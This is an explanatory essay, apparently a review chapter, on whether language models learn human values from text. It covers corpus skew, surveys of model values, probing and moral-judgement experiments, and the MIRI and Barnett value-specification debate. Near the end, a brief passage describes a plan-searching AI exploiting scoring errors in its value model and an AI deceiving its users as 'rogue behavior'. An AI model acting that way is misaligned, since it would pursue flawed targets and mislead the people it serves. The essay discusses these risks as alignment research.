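Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. If she keeps the next wallet because it belongs to a bully, keeping it has the higher reward under the rational explanation and the lower reward under the anti-rational one. Both explanations fit everything she will ever do, but they imply opposite ways of helping her. An assistant that accepted the anti-rational explanation would try to make sure she kept the first wallet, which is the worst possible outcome under the rational one.

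The obvious response is that the second explanation is absurdly complicated. Scientists regularly face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is hardly more complicated than the rational one. Whatever program describes the woman's real planner and real reward, a programmer can put a minus sign in front of each, and the two signs cancel. If the original takes 10,000 symbols, the reversed version takes perhaps 10,002. (The argument assumes an ordinary programming language, since a contrived one could make any description short.)

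A preference for simplicity can even favour a wrong answer. The shortest programs include ones that just list what the woman does and add that she wants to do exactly that, or that she wants nothing at all. In these descriptions she never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the true description has to be longer because it also records how far each action falls short of what she wanted. They give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and affected it more for chocolate than for wine. A program can predict these offers without specifying how much of each was a mistake, but it can't recover people's real preferences without that information.

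### What breaks the tie

People still work out each other's motives every day, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that their result applies to human observers too. They infer that people must share some assumptions, not learned by observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, an onlooker with the same innate drives can more easily guess what a hungry stranger wants.

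If we assume only that people choose what they want more often than what they don't want, we can rule out the worst explanation, that the woman is anti-rational. More specific assumptions rule out more explanations. Some of the methods that Armstrong and Mindermann review allow for a person giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate this bias together with the person's preferences. If the smoker never buys cigarettes for next week but always smokes the one in front of him, we can use such a method to infer that he wants to stop.

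Someone else could say that he enjoys smoking and dislikes planning ahead. People disagree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other answer. Shared assumptions therefore rule out bizarre explanations but leave the ones that people argue about.

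Text also contains testimony. The woman might write "I returned it because the owner would be worried". This does not strictly break the tie, because writing is behaviour too, and someone who always acts against her own goals might also misreport them. Her testimony helps only if most people mostly mean what they write, but that is a much weaker assumption than rationality, and some evidence supports it. In the home-rental experiments, what people said about their preferences largely matched what they chose. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* (2025), which compares survey answers with the wallet results, also cites several studies in which survey answers corresponded surprisingly well with behaviour in natural settings. Hardly anyone believes that people's words and choices are both the reverse of what they want, though this evidence cannot rule it out.

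A model may be able to learn these assumptions from the same text. "He only said that because he was jealous" attributes a motive. "She meant to phone but forgot" distinguishes a goal from a mistake, and psychology textbooks describe dozens of biases by name. To predict such sentences, a model has to learn which motives and mistakes people attribute to each other. This is an ordinary learning problem because the text contains examples of these attributions. Strimling and colleagues found that models can predict which behaviour people consider appropriate, so it is plausible that they can also learn how people explain behaviour.

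Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't rule this out. It shows that observation can't establish which explanation is true, but the model only has to learn which explanation people would give. The proof does apply to the next step, which is treating that explanation as true. Their imaginary observer can already predict everything the person will do, so a language model that predicted text perfectly would face the same limit. It could predict that nearly everyone would call the woman honest, but nothing in its training would require it to treat them as right. A developer has to add that assumption. Before language models, this would have meant writing out a detailed theory of human error. With a model that has already learned how people interpret each other, it may take little more than an instruction to interpret people as a sensible person would. The proof then seems mainly to show that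 somebody has to decide whose interpretations to trust, rather than that motives can't be learned from text.

The drawback is that the model would also learn people's mistakes about one another, such as the belief that the presence of bystanders doesn't affect whether someone helps. The corpus includes the research that corrects these mistakes, but it contains far more ordinary writing. A model also couldn't safely assume that people behave as it does. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models questionnaires and tasks from fields such as psychology, economics and game theory, and found that they were more inclined to cooperate than people are and more similar to one another.

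A good test of what models have learned would be to have them predict the result of a new field experiment that most people predict wrongly. The wallet experiment is no longer suitable because accounts of it are all over the web, and a model could have memorized the result.

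## Whose values does the record contain?

Polling firms choose respondents carefully to learn what a country values, but nobody chose the people whose writing fills a training corpus with that care. Only some people are online, only some of those write in public, a crawler copies part of what they write, and a developer keeps part of the copy. Each step leaves people out, often the same kinds of people as the step before, so modest gaps can add up to large ones.

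### Who is online, and who writes

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas. The gap between men (79%) and women (74%) is smaller.

People can use the internet without writing anything on it. A farmer who checks prices on her phone and watches videos in the evening counts as online, but she adds nothing to a text corpus. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, list what affects whether people contribute: money, literacy, location, disability, education, secure housing and personal inclination. Inclination probably matters a good deal even where everyone is online, because people who enjoy arguing in public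 write far more than people who don't.

Some groups write almost nothing. Small children have strong wishes, but only adults write them down. People who never learned to read, and communities that pass on their values through speech, song and example, appear mainly in what others write about them, such as a charity's report or an anthropologist's book. The same is true of most of the dead. Those who left writing usually had some schooling, and somebody had to keep their papers and later digitise them. Web text is also recent. Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* that the web archive behind most of GPT-3's training data went back only eight years.

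An outsider's description can be accurate about a group's customs and still miss what its members disagree about.

### What crawlers copy

Most web text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at over 300 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. Its most frequent sites include blogspot.com, Wikipedia, eBay and fandom.com, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans. The crawler doesn't copy pages that require a login, so it misses a lot of social media, such as a family's argument about a wedding in a private group.

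*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl with its share of the world's speakers. Dividing the first share by the second shows how well the archive represents a typical speaker of that language, with 1 meaning that the two shares are equal.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages ÷ speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
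| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

The archive has about 20 times as many pages per Japanese speaker as per Arabic speaker. English has by far the most pages overall, but fewer per speaker than German.

Estimates for the whole web differ. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at 20% of web pages, with Chinese just behind at 19%. Part of the difference may be that W3Techs counts sites while OBDILCI counts pages, and many sites have versions in several languages. If OBDILCI is right, there is far more Chinese writing online than the crawl contains, and the gap is due more to what the crawler collects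 than to what people write. However, some of OBDILCI's figures are themselves estimates.

### What developers keep

Developers then choose what to train on, and at this step English gains a great deal. The corpus for Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, was about 90% English, as Takase and Honda report in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026). Using the speaker figures above, Common Crawl has about three times as many pages per English speaker as per person who speaks no English. For Llama 2's corpus the ratio was about 40. (This is rough, because many English speakers also write in another language.)

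Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda estimated them for other open models. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted how many were in each language, assuming that the proportions would roughly match those in the training data. For Llama 2, the method ranked the languages in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of about 0.8). By this estimate, the other models' training data was also far more English than Common Crawl, even for models designed to be multilingual.

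The English in these corpora is mostly American. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched six pretraining corpora for 1,813 pairs of words that differ between American and British usage, like "color" and "colour". American spellings were the majority in all six, from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. Spelling is only a clue to values, and a large country will naturally write a lot. But people in India, Nigeria and Australia mostly learned British conventions, so their writing should have raised the British share.

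Filters remove still more. C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, leaves out sites on a blocklist and pages with words from a list of toxic terms. The result leaned heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). A word list flags the same words in an insult and in a victim's account of it, so this kind of filter probably removes some testimony about cruelty along with the cruelty.

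Newer filters score pages for quality. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes keeping only the top 10% or 33% of web documents by quality score in 20 well-documented languages, including Turkish, and a random sample in the others. If the score rewards polished prose, it will favour people with more education. A lawyer's essay on loyalty would then be more likely to be kept than a night-shift worker's rambling post about a friend, even if both express the same value.

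AI assistants wrote some of the newer text, which people published and crawlers copied with the rest. Developers also deliberately train models on other models' output, which is called distillation. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its GPT models, and there are anecdotes of DeepSeek's model introducing itself as GPT-4, as Haslett, Huang and colleagues recount in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025). Such text contains people's values as altered by an earlier model's training.

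### Models that answer like Americans

Some of the earliest evidence that models repeat the skew came from GPT-3, whose training data was over 93% English. Between June and October 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues had the model summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. It recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration and a feminist text by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice. It preserved the values in United Nations documents better. The researchers picked the texts themselves, and nobody can repeat the test because the original model no longer exists. Still, OpenAI had done little post-training on the model at the time, so when it replaced a text's argument with one more common in its training data, that was fairly direct evidence of the data's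 influence.

Two years later, in *Which Humans?*, Atari and different co-authors compared GPT models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey. The models' answers were closer to those of people in countries more culturally similar to the United States. An American company made the models, so this could reflect the company's choices rather than the training text.

Haslett and colleagues could partly separate the two, because by 2025 Chinese companies had strong models and the Chinese government required those models to reflect socialist values. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the newer moral foundations questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. Then they compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. Their measure of similarity is in effect a correlation, which is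 high if the model and the person rate the same items above and below their own averages.

All 20 models were closer to the Americans than to the Chinese respondents. On the survey questions, the correlation between a model's answers and an American's was about 0.30 higher than with a Chinese person's, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Asking in a person's own language raised the similarity by 0.04, and telling the model that it had the person's nationality raised it by about the same amount. The models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

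The moral foundations result is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the average Chinese answer on that questionnaire was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, perhaps because the Americans agreed with each other more. The models' answers were closer to the Americans' by a much larger margin, but the survey questions are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

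### The value profile of one person in ten

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with people from around the world instead of from two countries. They asked 106 models 242 World Values Survey questions, each in 625 contexts, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They converted the answers of about 95,000 survey respondents in the same way, then sorted the respondents into five groups with similar scores. The largest group contains 37.1% of people. The smallest, with 10.5%, scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

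To find how far a model is from people in general, they used the ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two or three dimensions to ten:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₁₀ − h₁₀)²]

where m₁ is the model's score on the first value and h₁ is the average human score. The average distance between people was 0.527. Twelve commercial models, most of which outsiders can't download, were on average 0.984 from the human mean. If the gap were the same on every value, that would be 0.31 on each. Ten smaller open models averaged 0.752.

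Nine of the 12 commercial models were nearest to the smallest human group. Only one of the ten smaller models was, so the finding doesn't hold for models in general. The finding for commercial models also depends a lot on one company, since six of the nine are versions of GPT. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearest to another group.

Even the nearest group can differ a lot from the models. That group values power highly, but power isn't among the top three values of any of the nine models. Stimulation ranks first for most of them, often followed by self-direction or hedonism. The models resemble the group in their scores for novelty and independence, but few people anywhere share the models' whole profile. The scores also depend on how the researchers matched survey questions to values, because the World Values Survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values.

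### How much of this comes from the corpus?

Post-training could make a model answer like an American even if its mostly English, largely American corpus did not. Developers commonly train assistants to avoid harm, and Haslett and colleagues point out that care, the foundation concerned with harm, is where Americans and models both scored much higher than the Chinese participants. Distillation could have spread one company's choices to other companies' models. Nayeem and Rafiei audited 21 public post-training datasets and found that American usage was the most common in every one.

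Zhang and colleagues compared base models with versions post-trained to follow instructions, and found that the scores moved in every model family. In Qwen, a Chinese family, they moved almost straight towards the human average, while in early Llama models they moved in a quite different direction. One therefore can't infer a base model's answers from those of the finished model, and outsiders have access to neither the base model nor the corpus for most commercial models.

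The cleanest test would be to train identical models on text from different societies, post-train them in the same way, and give them the same survey. Nobody seems to have done this at scale. The closest evidence is about knowledge of a culture rather than its values. Takase and Honda compared models on questions about Japan and found that scores rose with the computation spent on Japanese text, rather than with total computation. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a lot of Japanese, beat a mostly English model ten times its size on two of three tests. The fit was loose, since the models also differed in other ways. But it suggests that size alone doesn't make up for having too little text from a society, and a model that lacks the facts about a society is unlikely to have learned its values well.

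The American lean appeared in all 20 models that Haslett tested and persisted when the language changed. The other common objection, that the answers are too unstable to show anything, is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it. Nguyen and Ahmad did measure effects from rewording, and Zhang and colleagues report that contexts involving social norms significantly changed eight of the ten value scores. But Haslett used only one wording for each questionnaire, and Zhang and colleagues prompted their models mainly in English, so neither study covers the full range of ways people talk to a model.

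### A skewed average or a loss of variety?

Even a model that matches a country's average answer could misrepresent the country. Suppose half the population rates divorce 10, meaning always justifiable, and the other half rates it 1, meaning never justifiable. A model that answers 5.5 would match the average, but nobody in the country holds that view.

Zhang and colleagues used a second distance that counts both kinds of error. For a single value it reduces to

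distance² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spread)²

where spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. If people average 0.5 with a spread of 0.2, and a model averages 0.8 with a spread of 0.05, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.0225, so the misplaced average accounts for 80% of the total. Over all ten values, the real figure was about 92%. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other (0.484 at most). Eleven of the 21 models in this comparison also varied less than the people of any country.

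By this measure, the skewed average is a much greater distortion than the lost variety, but the measure limits how much lost variety can count. A model that always gave the same answer would add only the human spread to the total, while a misplaced average has no such limit. The human spread also comes from disagreement between individuals, whereas a model's spread comes from one system answering in different contexts. A model could therefore give nearly the same answer every time and still contain a great deal of information about who disagrees with that answer.

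Benkler and colleagues tested that knowledge in 2023, with a model from the GPT-3 family that OpenAI had post-trained. They told it to be, for example, a 30-year-old Nigerian woman, and asked about her fundamental beliefs and aspirations. A second program scored each answer on a scale from traditional to secular, and the researchers compared the scores with World Values Survey results for men and women of different ages in eight countries. Overall, the model's answers were more alike than real people's. For Americans, the model's answers accounted for about 80% of the variation between age and sex groups.

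The model accounted for 1% of the variation between groups of Nigerians, although its average error for Nigeria was the second smallest of the eight countries. It placed Nigerians about right on average but barely distinguished the more traditional groups from the less traditional ones. For the Czech Republic, it accounted for 57% of the variation between groups but rated the whole country as far too traditional. These results come from one old model, and the percentages are uncertain because there were only about a dozen groups per country.

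The Czech error is probably the easier one to repair. A national survey gives the correct average, and prompts can move a model towards a stated target. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a prompt raised a small model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85. Naming a nationality did much less in Haslett's study, so the developer has to know which values to change. For Nigeria, the developer would need to know how Nigerians differ from one another, and a survey covers only the questions somebody thought to ask. The loss of variety therefore looks like the more serious distortion for societies described mostly by outsiders. A young woman in Kano who disagrees with her parents about religion needs a model that has learned something about such disagreements, and an accurate national average would mostly reflect her parents' views.

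## How well do models trained on text know what people value?

A model's own survey answers are a poor guide to what it has learned about people, because it can learn what people value without giving the answers they would give. Researchers have tested this knowledge more directly by looking for it in models' internal representations, telling models to answer as people with particular values, and comparing models' moral judgements with people's.

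### A direction for pleasantness

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) is an early test of whether language models learn what people find pleasant without being taught. It uses pairs of short scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions. In one pair, somebody buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt the person's gums. ETHICS records which scenario in each pair people consider more pleasant.

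The best result came from text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns any text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions, and the researchers looked for a single direction in that space that tracks pleasantness. First they put both scenarios, S and T, into one prompt, such as "S is more pleasant than T", and took its embedding. They then swapped the scenarios and subtracted the second embedding from the first:

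difference = E(S, T) − E(T, S)

Anything the two prompts share, such as the toothbrush, should largely cancel out. Next they found the direction in which these differences vary most across thousands of pairs, called the first principal component. If an embedding had only two numbers, each difference would be a dot on a sheet of paper, and this direction would run along the length of the cloud of dots. They used the human answers only at the end, to decide which end of the line meant "more pleasant".

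On new pairs, this one direction identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older model trained on the whole ETHICS training set, scored 74.6%. A later version of the study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), reports 73.9% without any special prompt.

The direction depended on the choice of scenarios, and hardly at all on the human answers. The two scenarios in each pair differ mainly in pleasantness, so subtracting one from the other was likely to leave mostly that difference. The result shows that information about pleasantness is easy to extract from the embedding, but not that the model sorts text in general by pleasantness. Pleasantness is also only a small part of what people value. For example, people may value returning a lost wallet even if keeping it would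 be more pleasant.

Later work studied more than pleasantness. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that identified the moral foundations from activity in models' middle layers. But it also cites research in which models' judgements of concrete cases didn't match the principles they endorsed. Scores on ETHICS have also risen. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer open models, tested in English, scored 0.87 on the benchmark's pleasantness questions and 0.93 on everyday morality, where 1 is perfect.

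### Filling in the circle from one value

Schwartz's circle of values is based on correlations, such as the one between caring about rules and caring about tradition. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers show the same pattern. They gave six models a questionnaire on 19 values, 300 times for each type of prompt, and calculated how strongly each pair of values was correlated across the 300 sets of answers. They used the correlations to draw a map on which closely related values lie near each other. They then rotated this map to fit one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups and added up the squared distances between matching points, so a perfect match would score 0.

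When models weren't told whom to answer as, the match was poor for most of them, with scores of 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, although people rank it 16th, and ranked caring for those close to you 18th, although people rank it first. Models also gave inconsistent answers to items that measure the same value.

The researchers then told the models to answer as a person who cares about one particular thing, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". The scores fell to 0.23 for GPT-4 and 0.11 for Gemini. Each prompt mentioned only one value, and the models inferred how to rate the others. For nearly all the prompts, they rated values lower the further those values lay from the named one on the circle.

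Some of this may reflect knowledge of what words mean more than knowledge of people. Anyone who understands "obeying rules" and "respecting tradition" could guess that people who value one tend to value the other. A harder test is whether models can predict how people with a given value behave. Yehudai and colleagues compared the links between values and behaviour in models' answers with the links psychologists have found in people. The two sets of links had an average correlation of 0.78 for a game about giving money to charity and 0.73 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.45 for the causes people donate to and 0.39 for general helpfulness. Most of the behaviour was measured by questionnaire, so even the high figures concern what people say they do.

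The researchers also gave models a completed values questionnaire without saying which value mattered most to the respondent, so a model had to infer the person's values before predicting their behaviour. The average correlation dropped from 0.59 to 0.42, and the models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.68, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. People rarely state their main value in ordinary life, so these results suggest that models understand people less well than the neat circles imply.

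Post-training had already shaped the models in these experiments. Rozen and colleagues think the structure may come from pretraining but say it could also come from later training. Giving the same questionnaire to a base model, and again after each later stage of training, would help settle where the structure comes from.

### Agreement with moral judgements, and where it breaks

Larger models tend to agree more with people about moral dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The distance D between a model's preferences and people's shrank with the model's size S roughly as

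D ∝ S^(−0.10)

By this formula, a model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation, and larger models may also have had better post-training, so the formula can't show what more pretraining alone would do.

For simpler cases, the agreement can look almost perfect. One study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios were too similar to the training text. They changed a few words or letters in 30 of them to give them a very different meaning, and had 374 people rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

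| Original action → reworded action | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its owner → for its key | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigns to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

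Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original wording, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording. The new wording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. Centaur, one of the four models, had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments but did no better than the model it was built from.

People disagreed with each other more about the reworded scenarios, some of which are bizarre (one involves an elderly mosquito). That disagreement can't explain the drop, because there were enough raters to make the averages precise. The four models are old, and a current one would probably account for the possibility that somebody looking for the key to a briefcase may not mean to return it. Still, the experiment shows that a correlation of 0.95 on familiar sentences is weak evidence of how well a model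 will do on unfamiliar ones.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a mismatch that is harder to spot. It used a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated the doctor's character in each version, and their average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of 125 people. But each correlation rests on only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B's was 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost the same.

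The models and the people also disagreed about the doctor's motives. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, and suspected the whistleblower somewhat more of wanting to harm a colleague (by 0.66 points on a six-point scale). All five models rated the whistleblower as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their ratings of hostility differed little between the two doctors. A model can therefore correctly predict that people approve of someone but misjudge what motives people attribute to that person. Wu and Dreher can't tell whether the models' more favorable ratings of whistleblowers come from the corpus, from post-training or from how the models used the scale.

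Models from different companies make some of the same errors. In the experiment by Strimling and colleagues, four models predicted most American norms very well, but when one rated a behaviour too harshly or too leniently, the others tended to do the same (the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60). For example, all four were too harsh on mumbling at the movies, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. Averaging several models' answers would therefore remove less error than it would if their errors were independent.

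Agreement also depends on the language. Farid and colleagues gave 13 open models a set of dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Each language had its own judges, so the gap can't come from marking Hindi answers against American opinions. The models may have learned less about what Hindi speakers think, or they may just read and reason less well in Hindi.

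### Tracing answers back to the corpus

Researchers can search an open model's training data for text that resembles the model's answers. Farid and colleagues did this for OLMo-2-32B, using a tool that finds documents containing word-for-word stretches of an answer and ranks them by relevance. For 26,382 English answers to moral questions, 96.4% of the documents the tool retrieved came from pretraining, 0.8% from a middle stage and 2.8% from post-training. More than 90% came from a single collection of web pages.

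Pretraining uses far more text than the other stages, so documents picked at random would also come mostly from pretraining. The 96.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's moral knowledge comes from that stage. Post-training data is so much smaller that its 2.8% may be well above its share of the text.

Matching words don't show what caused an answer either, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model writes that a woman "should return the wallet to its owner", and the tool finds that phrase on a bus company's lost-property page. The model may have learned the rule from thousands of stories that never use the phrase, and it might have written the same sentence without that page. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers overlapped with the matched text, and the overlap was about the same for right and wrong answers. The model was therefore mostly not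 reciting, but the search can't show where most of each answer came from. To establish a cause, researchers would have to remove certain documents, retrain the model and see whether its answers changed.

The pleasantness experiment is better evidence that models gain some of this knowledge from general training on text, because nobody had trained the embedding model on ETHICS.

### Did language models solve the problem of specifying values?

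Long before these experiments, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that human values are too complex to write into a machine by hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, asked readers to imagine that their mother is trapped in a burning building and they wish for her to be further from its centre. A genie could grant this by throwing her out of the building. Wishing for her to be alive as well isn't enough, because she might survive with terrible burns. Yudkowsky wrote, "We value many things, and no they are not reducible to valuing happiness".

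Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 has weakened this worry. He agrees that MIRI always expected an advanced AI to understand human values. But such an AI might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 answers questions about which outcomes are good. Barnett argues that a programmer could use these answers as the function that MIRI thought would be so hard to write, with an accuracy "about as good as humans". He adds, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value."

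Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and "getting it into the AI's predictive model is not sufficient". He compared GPT-4's knowledge to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but is impossible to build for other reasons.

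MIRI's older writings, which Barnett quotes at length, give both men some support. In 2016 Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." This sounds like the problem that Barnett says has become easier. But MIRI's 2017 research agenda says that it isn't enough for a system to work out the intended goals, because its makers must also build it to pursue them. MIRI seems to have expected both problems to be hard, and language models have brought real progress on the first.

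That progress came earlier than MIRI had expected. In 2010 Yudkowsky thought that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If so, a machine that could explain human values in English would have come too late to help people align it. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to get so good at language so early.

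How much a language model's answers about values help with alignment depends partly on how the AI uses them. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that a short program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve alignment. A defender replied that a language model can be part of the AI, with access to all the AI's inputs, and can check every decision, which a stranger on the phone could not do. This is an advantage only if the model's judgements remain reliable when a powerful system acts on them.

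A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan is, in effect, also searching for scoring mistakes. Suppose a model rates 999 plans in 1,000 correctly and mistakenly gives the other one top marks. A system that considers a million plans will find about 1,000 of these mistakes, and if fewer than 1,000 of the plans are excellent, the plan it picks will probably be a bad one. GPT-4o-mini's approval of looking for the briefcase's key is this kind of mistake. Barnett can fairly answer that he claimed only human accuracy. But a person's snap judgements would also be an unsafe target for such a search, so human accuracy may not be enough here.

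However, an AI may not need such a complete target. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends most on whether an AI rejects opportunities for "rogue behavior", and less on whether it wants the same long-term outcomes as people. A system can refuse to deceive its users without a full theory of what makes life go well. On this view, the complexity of values matters less, but the AI has to refuse in every dangerous situation it meets, including ones that nobody has described.

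To test how far a model's knowledge of values goes beyond what people have already written, Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with the idea that the machine should work out what people would want after careful reflection, rather than follow a fixed list of goals.

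## How much of bodily experience can be learned from words?

Some of what people value depends on having a body. They want to avoid pain and hunger, they like being held, and a parent who stays up all night with a feverish baby acts partly on a memory of what fever feels like. People have written about all of this at length, but some researchers think that a model trained on text still misses part of what people care about, because reading about a toothache doesn't produce the pain.

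Such a model might get facts wrong, such as what people feel in their stomachs or do with their hands, or it might get the facts right but misjudge how much they matter. Experiments have mostly tested whether models get the facts right.

### Rating words by sense and body part

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of 4,442 English words with human ratings from two existing collections. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people had rated words on qualities that don't refer to any particular sense or body part, such as how good, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each thing through the actions of five parts of the body and through six senses, the sixth being interoception, or sensations from inside the body.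 For "flower", they would rate how much they experience it by smelling it and by moving their torso.

When the researchers asked the models the Lancaster questions, they replied that they had no biological body and could not experience anything. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience each thing, so the results concern what models have learned about people's experience.

The table counts the comparisons in which a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. Each comparison pairs one model with one feature.

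| Kind of feature | Examples | Comparisons where the model did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or body part | Good or bad, exciting or calm, size | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Touch, smell, interoception | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Hands and arms, mouth, torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 produced all the successes in the lower two rows. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how good or bad things are, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for using the hands and arms. The standard in the table is also lower than it sounds, because one person's ratings are erratic and a model that always gives a typical answer has an advantage. The model's failures are therefore more informative than its successes.

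Scoring one feature at a time can miss how the features combine. Pasta and roses both smell, but people find pasta more like noodles because of how it tastes and looks. To check whether models organise things in the same way, the researchers used representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between words. Suppose a person and a model rate three words from 0 to 5 for smell, taste and touch:

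| Word | Person's ratings | Model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 3, 5, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Noodles | 3, 4, 2 | 3, 5, 2 |
| Roses | 4, 0, 3 | 4, 2, 3 |

For the person, the distance from pasta to roses is √(1² + 5² + 1²), or about 5.2, and the distance from pasta to noodles is 1. For the model, those distances are 1.4 and 3. The model matches the person exactly on smell and touch, but it places pasta closer to roses than to noodles. The correlation between the person's ranking of the three distances and the model's is −0.5, where 1 would mean the same order.

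On this measure, OpenAI's two models were about 0.02 less similar to people for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 less similar for motor features. Google's two models were more than 0.2 less similar for both sensory and motor features. So the steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features is clearer in the table of successes than in these distances.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor motor results. People may rarely write about how they move because readers already know it, or understanding an action may depend more on having done it. Their data can't distinguish between the two.

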